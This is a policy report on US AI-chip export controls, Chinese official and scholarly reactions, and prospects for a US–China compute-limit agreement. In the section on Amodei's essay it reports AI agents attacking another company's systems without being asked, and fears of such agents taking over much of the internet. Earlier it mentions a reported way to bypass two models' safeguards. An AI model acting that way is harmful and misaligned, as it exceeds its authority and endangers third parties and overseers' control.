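# US chip export controls and the prospects for a US–China agreement to limit AI compute

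## What do the US chip controls restrict, and what would a limit on AI compute be?

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips since October 2022. Companies need a licence from the US Commerce Department to sell these chips, or the machines that make them, to Chinese buyers, and the original rules set refusal as the default. American officials justify the controls by citing military risk, while Chinese officials describe them as containment, an attempt to hold back China's development. Over the same period, scientists, former officials and, more cautiously, the two governments have discussed the dangers of powerful AI systems, and some participants want the United States and China to agree on limits.

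A limit on AI compute would restrict the computing power used to train and run AI systems, so an agreement would have to count the same chips that Washington withholds. The two governments could settle for much less, such as talking, promising to warn each other of incidents, or accepting rules of conduct that keep AI out of particular military decisions. Unlike a limit on compute, these measures would leave each side free to build as much as it can.

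### Why governments reach for the chips

A training run is the computation in which a developer builds a model from data. Engineers measure its size by counting arithmetic operations, each of them one FLOP, and the count is a product of four numbers:

**training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds**

Chips always run below their peak speed in training, because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. A developer might use 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If the chips average 40 per cent of that speed over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the run uses about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP. On the same assumptions, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs roughly 32,000 chips.

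Governments can restrict access to chips because chips are physical goods and few firms can make the best ones. They cannot embargo the time a developer spends running its chips, or the share of the chips' capacity it uses, which depends on its engineers' skill. *Beyond Chips*, a policy analysis from the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, argues that China has plenty of data, factories and trained people, which leaves compute as one of the few scarce inputs with a supply chain that other states can control. Citing Stanford's AI Index, it puts the American share of world AI computing capacity at 96 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, with Nvidia alone at 67 per cent. Those shares appear to be based on the company behind each chip rather than the chip's owner, so they show who can refuse to sell but are of little use for estimating how much compute China holds. One step up the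 supply chain, the United States, Europe and Japan together create 89 per cent of the value added in chipmaking equipment.

The formula counts operations, but a developer with better algorithms gets a more capable model from the same number of them. The American Action Forum cites DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that built strong models despite limited compute, as a sign that adaptation can offset part of a shortage. It expects export controls to slow China's progress but not stop it. A limit agreed between the two countries would not account for better algorithms either.

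### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export rules, announced the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. The restrictions on chipmaking equipment took effect the same day, those on Americans who help Chinese chip factories on 12 October, and those on the chips themselves on 21 October, according to the Bureau's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Exporters then needed a licence to send China advanced AI chips, computers containing them, or a range of goods bound for a Chinese supercomputer. The controls also covered some chips made outside the United States, under rules that treat certain foreign products as American for licensing purposes.

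The equipment restrictions targeted China's ability to make substitutes. They covered factories producing logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below with newer, non-planar transistors, DRAM at 18 nanometres or below, or flash memory with 128 or more layers. Licence applications to supply Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial, while the Bureau said it would decide case by case on multinationals' plants in China.

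In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security justified the rule by saying that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and watch its own citizens. It added that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which joins civilian and defence industry, makes it hard to tell which goods are meant for a military user. The Bureau's stated targets were military and repressive uses, but the licence requirement for chips applied to China as a whole, so civilian users such as hospitals and online shops lost access too.

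A year later the Bureau rewrote the definition of a restricted chip. The 2022 definition covered only chips that were fast and could also exchange data quickly with other chips, so a designer could slow the connections, keep the computing speed and sell the chip legally. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) announced new rules on 17 October 2023 that dropped the test of connection speed. Failing either of the two remaining tests was enough to bring a chip under control. One is total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The other is performance density, the TPP per square millimetre of silicon, which covers small chips that a buyer might combine in place of a few large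 ones.

The main threshold is 4,800 TPP. An H100 performs roughly 1,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of about 16,000. The Bureau also set a second band below the main threshold. According to Export Compliance Daily, it covers chips from 2,400 to 4,800 TPP at moderate density, or from 1,600 TPP upwards at a somewhat higher density. For chips in this band, an exporter could notify the government and wait up to 25 days to learn whether the sale could proceed without a licence. The Bureau said it widened the definition because some chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications.

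The 2023 rules also covered more countries. The final text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), took effect on 17 November 2023 and extended the presumption of denial to Macau and to every country under a US arms embargo, 22 in all including China. The licence requirement now also applied wherever the chips went if the buyer's ultimate parent was headquartered in one of these places, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Dubai counted as Chinese. For a further group of countries, which the Bureau feared were serving as transit points, exporters needed a licence but could expect to get one.

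In its last days the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Published on 15 January 2025, it required a licence for advanced chips worldwide and, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) noted, for some unpublished model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Its most unusual feature was a quota system. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* set allocations of TPP for individual countries and promised a public running count of how much licences had used. Companies with special authorisation had their own allocations. Nobody had to comply for 120 days, and the rule was dropped before then. On 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced in the Bureau's *Department of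 Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it was rescinding the rule, saying that it burdened American companies and demoted dozens of friendly countries to a second tier. The under secretary in charge told his enforcement staff to ignore it.

The controls on China itself stayed in place, though the US government made separate, partly looser decisions about two Nvidia chips, the H20 and the H200. In June 2026 it also briefly restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two AI models from the American developer Anthropic. According to the American Action Forum, the government was concerned about the models' cyber capabilities and a reported way to bypass their safeguards.

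The controls left a large gap, because a Chinese firm that could not buy an H100 could apparently still rent one in a data centre abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, well above what their economies would suggest, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Bureau's own earlier advice had contributed to this. It had told companies that renting out computing capacity fell outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

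The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) was filed on 16 November 2026 and took effect on publication three days later. It requires an exporter to get a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will supply a significant volume of compute to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. (The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, in line with a recent executive order.) A data centre also needs a licence if it takes on such customers later, and one that already serves them has 90 days to obtain it. The recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are exempt. The rule also requires a licence for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company that meets reporting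 conditions, and it formally repeals the diffusion rule.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million TPP, at one site or across several sites linked so that they work as one. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that this equals about 750 H100s or H200s. The worked example above uses a cluster of this size, which in 90 days can complete about a fortieth of a 10^26 run. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough capacity abroad to run a service or train a modest model without triggering the new requirement. Above the threshold, the Bureau has promised to weigh applications case by case.

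Lawyers dispute whether the prohibition is new. The Bureau says its 2023 wording already forbade these rentals, which would retroactively make years of business in South-East Asia unlawful. Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's claims about past deployments contestable. WilmerHale points out that the Bureau had backed a bill in Congress to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation.

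All of these rules were "interim final" rules, which a US agency issues before it collects comments. The Bureau defended the practice in 2023 by arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. Repeal can be even quicker. A press release and an instruction to enforcement staff were enough to stop the diffusion rule. The Commerce Department says it briefed and consulted close allies on the 2022 controls, but it did not need their consent or China's.

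### What an agreement could limit

With an export control, one state decides what another may have and enforces that decision on the sellers. It does not need the target's consent and accepts no limit itself. A mutual limit binds both states, so both must sign it, and it lasts only as long as each prefers it to the alternative. Export controls work if they keep the other side behind, and the Bureau said in May 2025 that its actions would "maintain global AI dominance". A mutual limit sets a level of compute, and it can succeed whether the gap between the two countries shrinks, grows or stays the same.

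"Limiting compute" could mean several things, and the training-run formula helps to tell them apart.

| Subject of agreement | What it would fix | What it would leave free |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | The chips, or their total speed, that a country or company may hold | How long the chips run, and for what purpose |
| Training-run limit | The total FLOP spent on training one model | The stock of chips, and the compute for running finished models |
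| Freeze on growth | Additions to the stock after an agreed date | Use of everything already in place |
| Reporting and inspection | What each side must disclose and let the other check | All quantities |

A compute cap slows large training runs without setting a maximum size. On the earlier assumptions, a developer with 32,000 H100s reaches 10^26 FLOP in 90 days and 2 × 10^26 in 180 days. The cap would also restrict ordinary use, since the chips that train models also run them for customers. This makes it the more burdensome commitment for a country with a large AI industry.

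A training-run limit would let both countries keep building data centres indefinitely, provided that no single model used more than the agreed amount of compute in training. But the size of a cluster would be little help in checking compliance, because a tenth of the chips can do the same run in ten times the time. The negotiators would also have to define a single run, because a developer can train a model, pause, and resume months later with new data, or train several parts and combine them.

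A freeze on the number of chips would let each side keep adding compute by replacing old chips with faster ones, so a workable freeze would have to limit a measure of performance such as TPP. A freeze could also be partial, allowing compute to grow at an agreed rate.

Under a reporting and inspection agreement, each government would declare its large data centres, its chips or its biggest training runs, and give the other some way to check. This would not itself set a ceiling. The governments could agree to this alone as a modest first step, or use it to verify compliance with any of the ceilings.

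Parts of the US rules already resemble these arrangements. The country allocations of January 2025 had the form of compute caps, with a unit, a limit for each country and a running count, but Washington set the limits and set none for itself. The 2022 package also relied on inspection. American officials check how foreign buyers use controlled goods, and in China they need Beijing's cooperation to do so. The Bureau announced that if a host government stalled a check for 60 days, it would put the company concerned on a list of unverified buyers. After a further 60 days of sustained non-cooperation, it would start moving the company to the Entity List, which brings much harsher restrictions. China has no matching right to inspect data centres in the United States. Congress is considering a Chip Security Act that would require better tracking of the chips themselves.

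An agreement could borrow its terms from the existing US controls. The 2026 rule alone contains a unit of measurement, a test for treating linked sites as one, an exemption for a civilian use, and a way of attributing compute to a country through corporate ownership. Beijing might not accept these terms, however, because they were drafted for use against it.

A mutual limit on AI compute would not logically require the US to end its chip controls. The two governments could cap training runs at the same level while the US continued to refuse to sell China the chips needed to reach it. China would have little obvious reason to sign such an agreement, though different terms might give it one.

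### What it would mean to foreclose a deal

Foreclosing an agreement means making it unattainable. If the controls add years to a negotiation or lead Beijing to demand more in return, they make a deal slower or harder to reach, which is a weaker claim and needs weaker evidence. The level of agreement also matters, because controls that don't affect talks or incident warnings might still make a compute cap unattainable.

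The strong claim is that the controls rule out any agreement to limit compute. For this to be true, there must be no limit, on any terms, that both governments would prefer to no agreement, and the controls must be the reason. If Washington and Beijing would have refused a cap anyway, because each hopes to win the AI race or neither can verify the other's compliance, then the controls did not prevent an agreement.

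The US can relax its chip controls as abruptly as it imposed them, so the controls themselves are unlikely to be a permanent obstacle to an agreement. Some of their effects could outlast them, such as a Chinese chip industry that no longer needs American suppliers, or a settled belief in Beijing that any American proposal on compute is an attempt at containment. The controls imposed since October 2022 would permanently prevent an agreement only if they have had effects that no later concession can undo, and those effects rule out every verifiable limit on compute that the two governments would otherwise have accepted.

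## How do Chinese officials and scholars interpret the controls?

Chinese officials treat the national-security case for the chip controls as a pretext for containment. Chinese scholars tend to agree, but some still want Beijing and Washington to work together on AI safety, while others see American safety proposals as part of the same campaign. Neither position shows whether China would accept a limit on compute, because it could object to being denied chips but still accept a rule that binds both countries.

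### The official position

On 8 October 2022, the day after the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the first broad controls, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that the United States was abusing export controls to block Chinese companies and preserve its technological hegemony. China challenged the controls at the World Trade Organization that December. In March 2023 Xi Jinping made a broader charge, telling political advisers in Beijing that Western countries led by the United States were practising all-round containment, encirclement and suppression of China.

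The ministries still use much the same language. When the Commerce Department restricted remote access to chips on 16 November 2026, both replied the next day. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun, quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security, interfering in China's trade with other countries and suppressing its high-tech industries. He called this economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", the usual Chinese term for US rules that apply in third countries. The complaint about third countries fits this rule better than most of the controls, because the rule governs what a data centre in Malaysia may rent to a Chinese company.

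The Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from a consensus between the two presidents, undermined market rules and destabilised the semiconductor supply chain, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). In the same statement, it threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted and asked Washington to return to consultation. It did not address the American argument about military uses or mention AI safety. The ministry treated the rule as a breach of a trade understanding, which Washington could repair by withdrawing or softening the rule.

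Under an unwritten part of that understanding, Washington had held off new technology restrictions while China kept critical minerals flowing to the United States, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). The rule also threatened a large share of China's computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of the country's advanced compute by the end of 2027. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council told The Business Times that export controls upset Beijing more than almost anything, except perhaps Taiwan.

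Chinese officials adjust their tone to the latest American decision. In December 2025, when the American chipmaker AMD held licences to sell some of its AI chips to China, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said only that he hoped the United States would take concrete steps to keep supply chains stable, as Pakistan Today reported. Mao was almost as mild on 13 November 2026, three days before the remote-access rule. Asked whether the expected restrictions would violate the trade agreement, she repeated that China opposed the abuse of export controls, then said that both countries should carry out what their presidents had agreed, according to Global Times' *China opposes abuse of export controls amid reported new US chip restrictions*. Beijing may treat the controls as one grievance among many, which it presses or plays down as the relationship requires. It is equally possible that officials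 firmly believe the controls are meant to contain China and vary only how strongly they say so.

China's proposals for governing AI worldwide include the same complaint. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, one day after Washington widened its definition of a restricted chip. In it, the Chinese government opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. It also opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", but it supports testing AI systems according to their level of risk.

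The initiative leaves room for a mutual limit on compute, since such a limit would not be unilateral. But it also opposes groups that obstruct development, which would be harder to reconcile with a limit that kept China permanently behind.

Xi has since given safety more prominence. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that Xi devoted one of the four parts of his speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 to it. Xi urged countries to set up early-warning and emergency-response systems, prevent malicious use and keep AI under human control. In the passages Xiao quotes, Xi asked each government to manage the risks of AI but did not propose a cap on its development.

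### Scholars on containment and cooperation

Xiao is deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and writes often for foreign readers. She accepts much of the containment reading. In her April 2026 article *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, she argued that Washington increasingly wanted to slow its competitors as well as lead in AI. She wrote that American policy had moved from ethical risks and algorithmic harms towards strategic competition, and that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were becoming gatekeepers of the most advanced systems. She thought the controls were constraining China's usual routes to foreign technology while speeding up its efforts to develop its own.

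She also feared that security arguments would become "tools of exclusion". An American proposal to limit compute on safety grounds could meet the same suspicion, particularly if it came from the companies that already have the most chips.

Xiao still supports cooperation on AI safety. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), published shortly before Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May, she acknowledged that no major power wants to fall behind in AI. But she argued that neither country can manage AI-enabled cyberattacks or biological weapons alone, and that Washington should stop viewing every question of AI governance in terms of containment. If each side sees every advance by the other as its own loss, she wrote, safety cooperation becomes politically difficult just when the two countries most need it.

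By September the two governments had agreed to open an official dialogue on AI, and Xiao turned to the conditions for its success. She asked them to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a meeting. The request is modest because it would leave every existing control in place and affect only the timing of new ones. She also wrote that her own government had called for substantive technical talks without publishing a clear agenda, which left the United States to propose many of the topics.

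Xiao's own agenda begins with misuse by criminals and terrorists. She suggested that the two governments could designate critical infrastructure as protected and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber operations. For malfunctioning AI systems, she proposed common evaluation methods, shared expectations about testing before release, and a technical working group that meets regularly. She also wanted agencies on each side to name emergency contacts, because a government might mistake a technical failure for an attack. None of these proposals would limit the size of a training run or the number of chips a country may hold, and Xiao does not say whether she considers such limits undesirable or just unachievable.

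Washington soon did what she had advised against. The November rule came days before Xi was due to host Trump in Shenzhen, with the first meeting of the new AI dialogue also expected, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. On 17 November the Commerce Ministry responded by threatening retaliation and requesting talks, but it did not make the AI dialogue conditional on the rule's withdrawal.

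Liu Chong addresses limits more directly. He works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank under the Ministry of State Security. Liu wants the two countries to agree on shared terms for AI risks, including when a developer should slow or halt training. But he rejects a single fixed threshold, and that seems to rule out limiting every developer's training runs to a set amount of compute, such as 10^26 FLOP.

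There are reasonable grounds for that position, since a compute threshold set today would lose its meaning as algorithms improve and would suit some countries better than others. Halting training when a model shows a dangerous ability avoids both problems, but inspectors would find it harder to check. They could estimate FLOP from the chips used and their running time, whereas they would need access to the model, or trust in the developer's tests, to learn what it can do. Liu's views are worth noting because he works at a state think tank, but they do not commit the state.

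Other scholars attribute the controls to politics inside the United States. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University called the November rule hasty and said that domestic pressure and rivalry between departments were driving American "technological containment". He argued that the Commerce Department was eager to prove to its critics that it had not gone soft on China. The Bureau of Industry and Security had announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting of the rule. If Chen is right, Beijing has a practical reason to doubt any bargain over chips, because the officials who negotiate it might lose control of the policy.

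Xin Qiang of Fudan University expected the costs of the controls to build resistance to them in the United States. In December 2025, Pakistan Today quoted him as saying that American chipmakers risked losing the Chinese market permanently as Chinese firms developed substitutes, and that many American businesses feared further confrontation.

Most of these remarks about chips come from Global Times, a state newspaper that chooses which experts it quotes, so they are better evidence of what Beijing wants foreigners to hear than of the range of opinion among Chinese specialists. They are also inconsistent, since officials accuse Washington of suppressing Chinese industry while the experts in Global Times say that the November rule will not stop China's progress in AI. Chris McGuire writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Chinese companies and government leaders have repeatedly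 called the controls the biggest constraint on the country's AI development. McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Joe Biden's National Security Council, wants tighter controls and so has an interest in showing that they work, but Chinese companies also have an interest in appearing unharmed.

### An American call to slow down, and the replies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, defended the chip controls while calling on AI developers to improve their models more slowly, so that work on safety could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems were beginning to speed up the development of their successors, and in July a large group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, without being asked to. Amodei worried that a more capable group could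 take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check its safety practices. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. He described this as pacing and said it did not mean halting model training. His limits on the rate of progress would serve a similar purpose to a compute cap, though he did not propose one.

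Amodei wanted the United States to slow AI development while keeping its lead. He wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, and that pacing AI globally would require China's cooperation, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). He urged Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He also wanted measures against distillation, training one model on another's outputs, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

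The proposal's two halves, an American slowdown and export controls on China, depend on each other. If American developers slow down while Chinese developers do not, the gap between them closes. By holding China back, the controls would let American companies use part of their lead to work on safety. Beijing could obviously object that China would have to stay behind so that American companies could slow down without losing their lead.

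Chinese replies came within two days. Guo, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition would disrupt the global governance of AI and serve no one's interest. A Global Times editorial, quoted in NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*, accused Amodei of trying to curb China's AI development through technological barriers, protect an American monopoly and shut China out of global governance. But the newspaper accepted that AI could escape human control, and argued that excluding China would make this more likely.

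China Daily, the state's main English-language newspaper, disputed Amodei's motives but agreed about some of the dangers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that the newspaper thought his plan and other American executives' support for it were meant to blunt China's advance, win favourable policies at home and keep investors interested in American AI. The newspaper compared the proposal to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. But it wanted China and the United States to cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone, and it welcomed their planned dialogue. Chinese regulators have also said that AI development needs monitoring because it might go beyond human control.

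Three experts quoted by Global Times criticised different parts of the proposal. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said Amodei contradicted himself by accepting that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation while seeking to restrict China's chips, computing power and models and openly hoping to widen the American lead. Xiao pointed out that Anthropic competes commercially with Chinese companies' open models. Liu Shaoshan, an AI researcher in Shenzhen, argued that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe its technology as decisive for national security. His argument helps explain why state media treated a personal essay almost as American policy.

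The essay was not American policy. Trump described efforts to slow AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. He and the Chinese newspapers both rejected the essay because each expected it to benefit the other's country.

Chinese leaders also worry about what a hostile power could do with advanced AI. The day after Amodei published his essay, Chen Yixin, a senior security official, warned that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten China's political and ideological security and its critical infrastructure. He accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. This concern gives China a possible reason to want limits on the leading American developers and a strong reason to catch up with them.

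In November, Amodei still favoured coordinating with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls", the third step in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He called a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because, in his view, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. That month, Washington introduced the kind of remote-access restrictions he had requested.

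### Arms control as a struggle

The Chinese replies to Amodei were mostly about the terms and who had proposed them. McGuire offers a reason why Beijing might reject limits on almost any terms. He expects the Chinese government to see any agreement that limits its AI capabilities as arms control. Leading strategists of the People's Liberation Army, he writes, describe arms control as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages. He says they believe that Soviet concessions in arms talks with the United States weakened the Soviet Union and contributed to its decline.

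The strategists' argument would apply easily to compute. The country with more chips gains most from a freeze, because the freeze preserves its lead without further effort. That country can also propose the freeze when the timing suits it and press for units of measurement that favour its industry. Inspections might reveal weaknesses that the country behind would prefer to hide. A Chinese strategist who reasoned this way would see a compute cap proposed by the US as a continuation of the chip controls, and a worse one, because China would have agreed to it.

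McGuire does not name the strategists and quotes only a single word from them, so his account is little evidence of how many officers hold this view or whether it influences China's civilian leaders. Official Chinese defence white papers from around 2000 contain a milder version of this view, warning that arms control should not become a tool for strong countries to control weaker ones or seek one-sided military superiority. The white papers objected to unequal arms control, not to arms control in general. China had already joined several arms control treaties by then, including the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the same weapons for every member and allows international inspections.

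McGuire is more pessimistic. He argues that China's leaders never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which persuaded American and Soviet leaders to take nuclear agreements seriously. He also notes that the Chinese delegation complained about the chip controls at the only previous official AI talks, in Geneva in 2024. He thinks an effective agreement is unattainable as long as China believes it can catch up and does not fear reprisal for cheating.

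Yet he does not think the Chinese view of arms control makes a deal impossible. He expects Beijing would negotiate if the American lead grew wide enough to frighten it, because even modest constraints on American AI would then serve its interests. In his view, Chinese leaders judge a limit by its effect on the balance of power, as leaders elsewhere often do. They would therefore resist a compute cap while they expected to catch up, but might welcome one if they expected to fall further behind.

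### Objections to the controls, to American motives and to limits

Beijing objects to the controls as a policy that Washington can change. The ministries have tied their threats to particular rules and kept asking for consultation. If this were China's only objection, easing the controls might be enough to open a negotiation on compute. In their November statements, however, the ministries did not offer to accept limits in exchange for chips, or make ending the controls a condition for discussing limits.

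Chinese distrust of American motives would probably outlast the controls, partly because American companies have openly said they want to stay ahead. In a paper setting out two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic wrote that the main task for the United States and its allies was to avoid squandering their advantage by making it easier for China's ruling party to catch up. From this statement alone, a Chinese reader could reasonably suspect that a safety proposal from Anthropic would serve the same goal.

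Some Chinese engineers share the suspicion. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote a widely read blog post the day after Amodei's essay appeared. He argued that everyone should have open and cheap access to the most advanced AI, and said he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it (Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). But he did not celebrate the race, and he expected AI to match his own specialist skills within a year. He said he kept working because other companies would build the same systems without him. Advocates of mutual limits similarly argue that competitors who would all prefer to slow down cannot do so alone. Liu might still distrust a limit drafted in the United States. A ceiling that constrained American developers at least as much as Chinese ones would do more to ease that suspicion than selling China a few more chips.

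There is much less evidence that China objects to limits themselves. Xiang attacked the combination of pacing and chip restrictions, and the state newspapers complained that Amodei's plan left China out. Someone who rejected any slowdown would have little reason to complain about being left out of one, although the complaint may only be a convenient way to embarrass Washington. McGuire's military strategists come closest to objecting in principle. But Liu Chong is willing to discuss when training should slow or halt, which suggests that not everyone shares their view, even within institutions close to the security services.

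Chinese authors' published work is an imperfect guide to their views. Liu Shengyu broke off one passage of his post because he feared censors would block it, and a scholar who wanted binding limits on Chinese developers might be equally careful. Officials have had little need to take a position, since Trump has rejected a slowdown too. Unless Washington offers to cap its own compute, Beijing can condemn the controls and American motives without saying whether it would accept the same cap.

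## What have the two governments agreed on AI while the controls were in force?

Since US chip controls began in October 2022, the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of serious AI incidents and to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to the US Treasury Secretary, their presidents have also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI. Neither government has published any commitment to limit compute. The controls stayed in force throughout, and two of the presidents' summits took place within two days of new controls taking effect.

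### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

On 15 November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, for what the Los Angeles Times describes as the two countries' first high-level talks on the dangers of AI. Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, seemed to seriously want a line between Washington and Beijing for AI emergencies, and the presidents approved official talks for the following year. Xi agreed to these talks even though the US had announced a wider definition of restricted chips four weeks earlier, in a rule that took effect two days after the meeting.

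The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, supported by the science, planning, internet and industry agencies, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Afterwards each government issued its own summary of the meeting, but the two produced no joint statement, project or rules.

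Four people who attended, apparently on the American side, told the Los Angeles Times that the US delegation arrived with high hopes and soon lost them. They said the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the discussion to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials "naturally view" any American initiative to restrict a capability "as being a trap".

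Chinese accounts of the Geneva talks confirm that China complained about the chip controls, but not that the talks collapsed. According to Geopolitechs' summary of the Chinese readout, China objected strongly to American pressure on its AI sector, including the chip controls. It also called the talks in-depth, professional and constructive, and said it would keep carrying out what the presidents had agreed. The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes Geneva as a pivotal step. It lists technological risks and global governance among the subjects discussed, and mentions chips only indirectly, if at all, under each side's other concerns.

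These accounts are compatible, since a delegation can protest about chips and still discuss risk. They differ over how much of the meeting the protest took up, and whether China used it to avoid what the Americans had come to discuss. The choice of delegates may partly explain the mismatch. China sent diplomats who manage relations with the United States and would naturally raise Beijing's main grievance against it, while the Americans sent specialists in AI and technology security.

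Sullivan also gave a reason for China's lack of interest that was unrelated to chips. He thought Chinese officials were less convinced than Americans that the goal to plan for was artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as a system able to do any intellectual task a person can. They therefore found talk of losing control of such a system abstract. If he is right, Geneva might have disappointed the Americans even without the controls. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that the Chinese were so indifferent. He points out that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely and have complained openly about their shortage of compute.

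Sullivan's remark about a trap calls for some caution, because he oversaw the chip controls and had reason to portray Chinese suspicion as a reflex rather than a response to them. American officials have a similar suspicion. The Los Angeles Times reports that Washington now believes earlier agreements, on China's entry into the World Trade Organization and on cybersecurity, put American companies at a disadvantage. Talks on AI could follow the same pattern, with Beijing winning concessions by pleading that it is behind.

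In November 2024, six months after Geneva, China accepted a restriction that the United States also wanted. Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima, and the White House announced that both sides had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Geopolitechs, this was in practice the first time the two countries' leaders had confirmed that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike.

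The published wording of the Lima statement is narrower than the Los Angeles Times's description of it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. Command and control also includes the sensors, communications and planning systems that inform a decision, and the statement left both countries free to use AI in all of them. It included no means of verification. Sullivan valued it mainly as a precedent, "a breaking of the seal". His remark about a trap cannot apply to every restriction, because this one bound both countries equally, took no chips from either and required no inspectors. Two months after the statement, the Biden administration published its worldwide diffusion rule.

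### The break in 2025 and the Beijing summit

The second round of official talks did not follow, and according to the Fudan University researchers, it never reached the agenda after Trump returned to office in January 2025. Sullivan says he urged the incoming team to continue the dialogue but found them not particularly interested. As a Democrat describing his successors, he may be biased, but Geopolitechs also calls the US government lukewarm in this period and says the real negotiations on AI were about chips and compute restrictions. The longest break in the talks therefore seems to have resulted from Washington's lack of interest in AI safety diplomacy rather than a Chinese boycott over the controls.

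Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, and the two sides named AI as a promising area for cooperation, according to Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026). The meeting did not restart the talks either.

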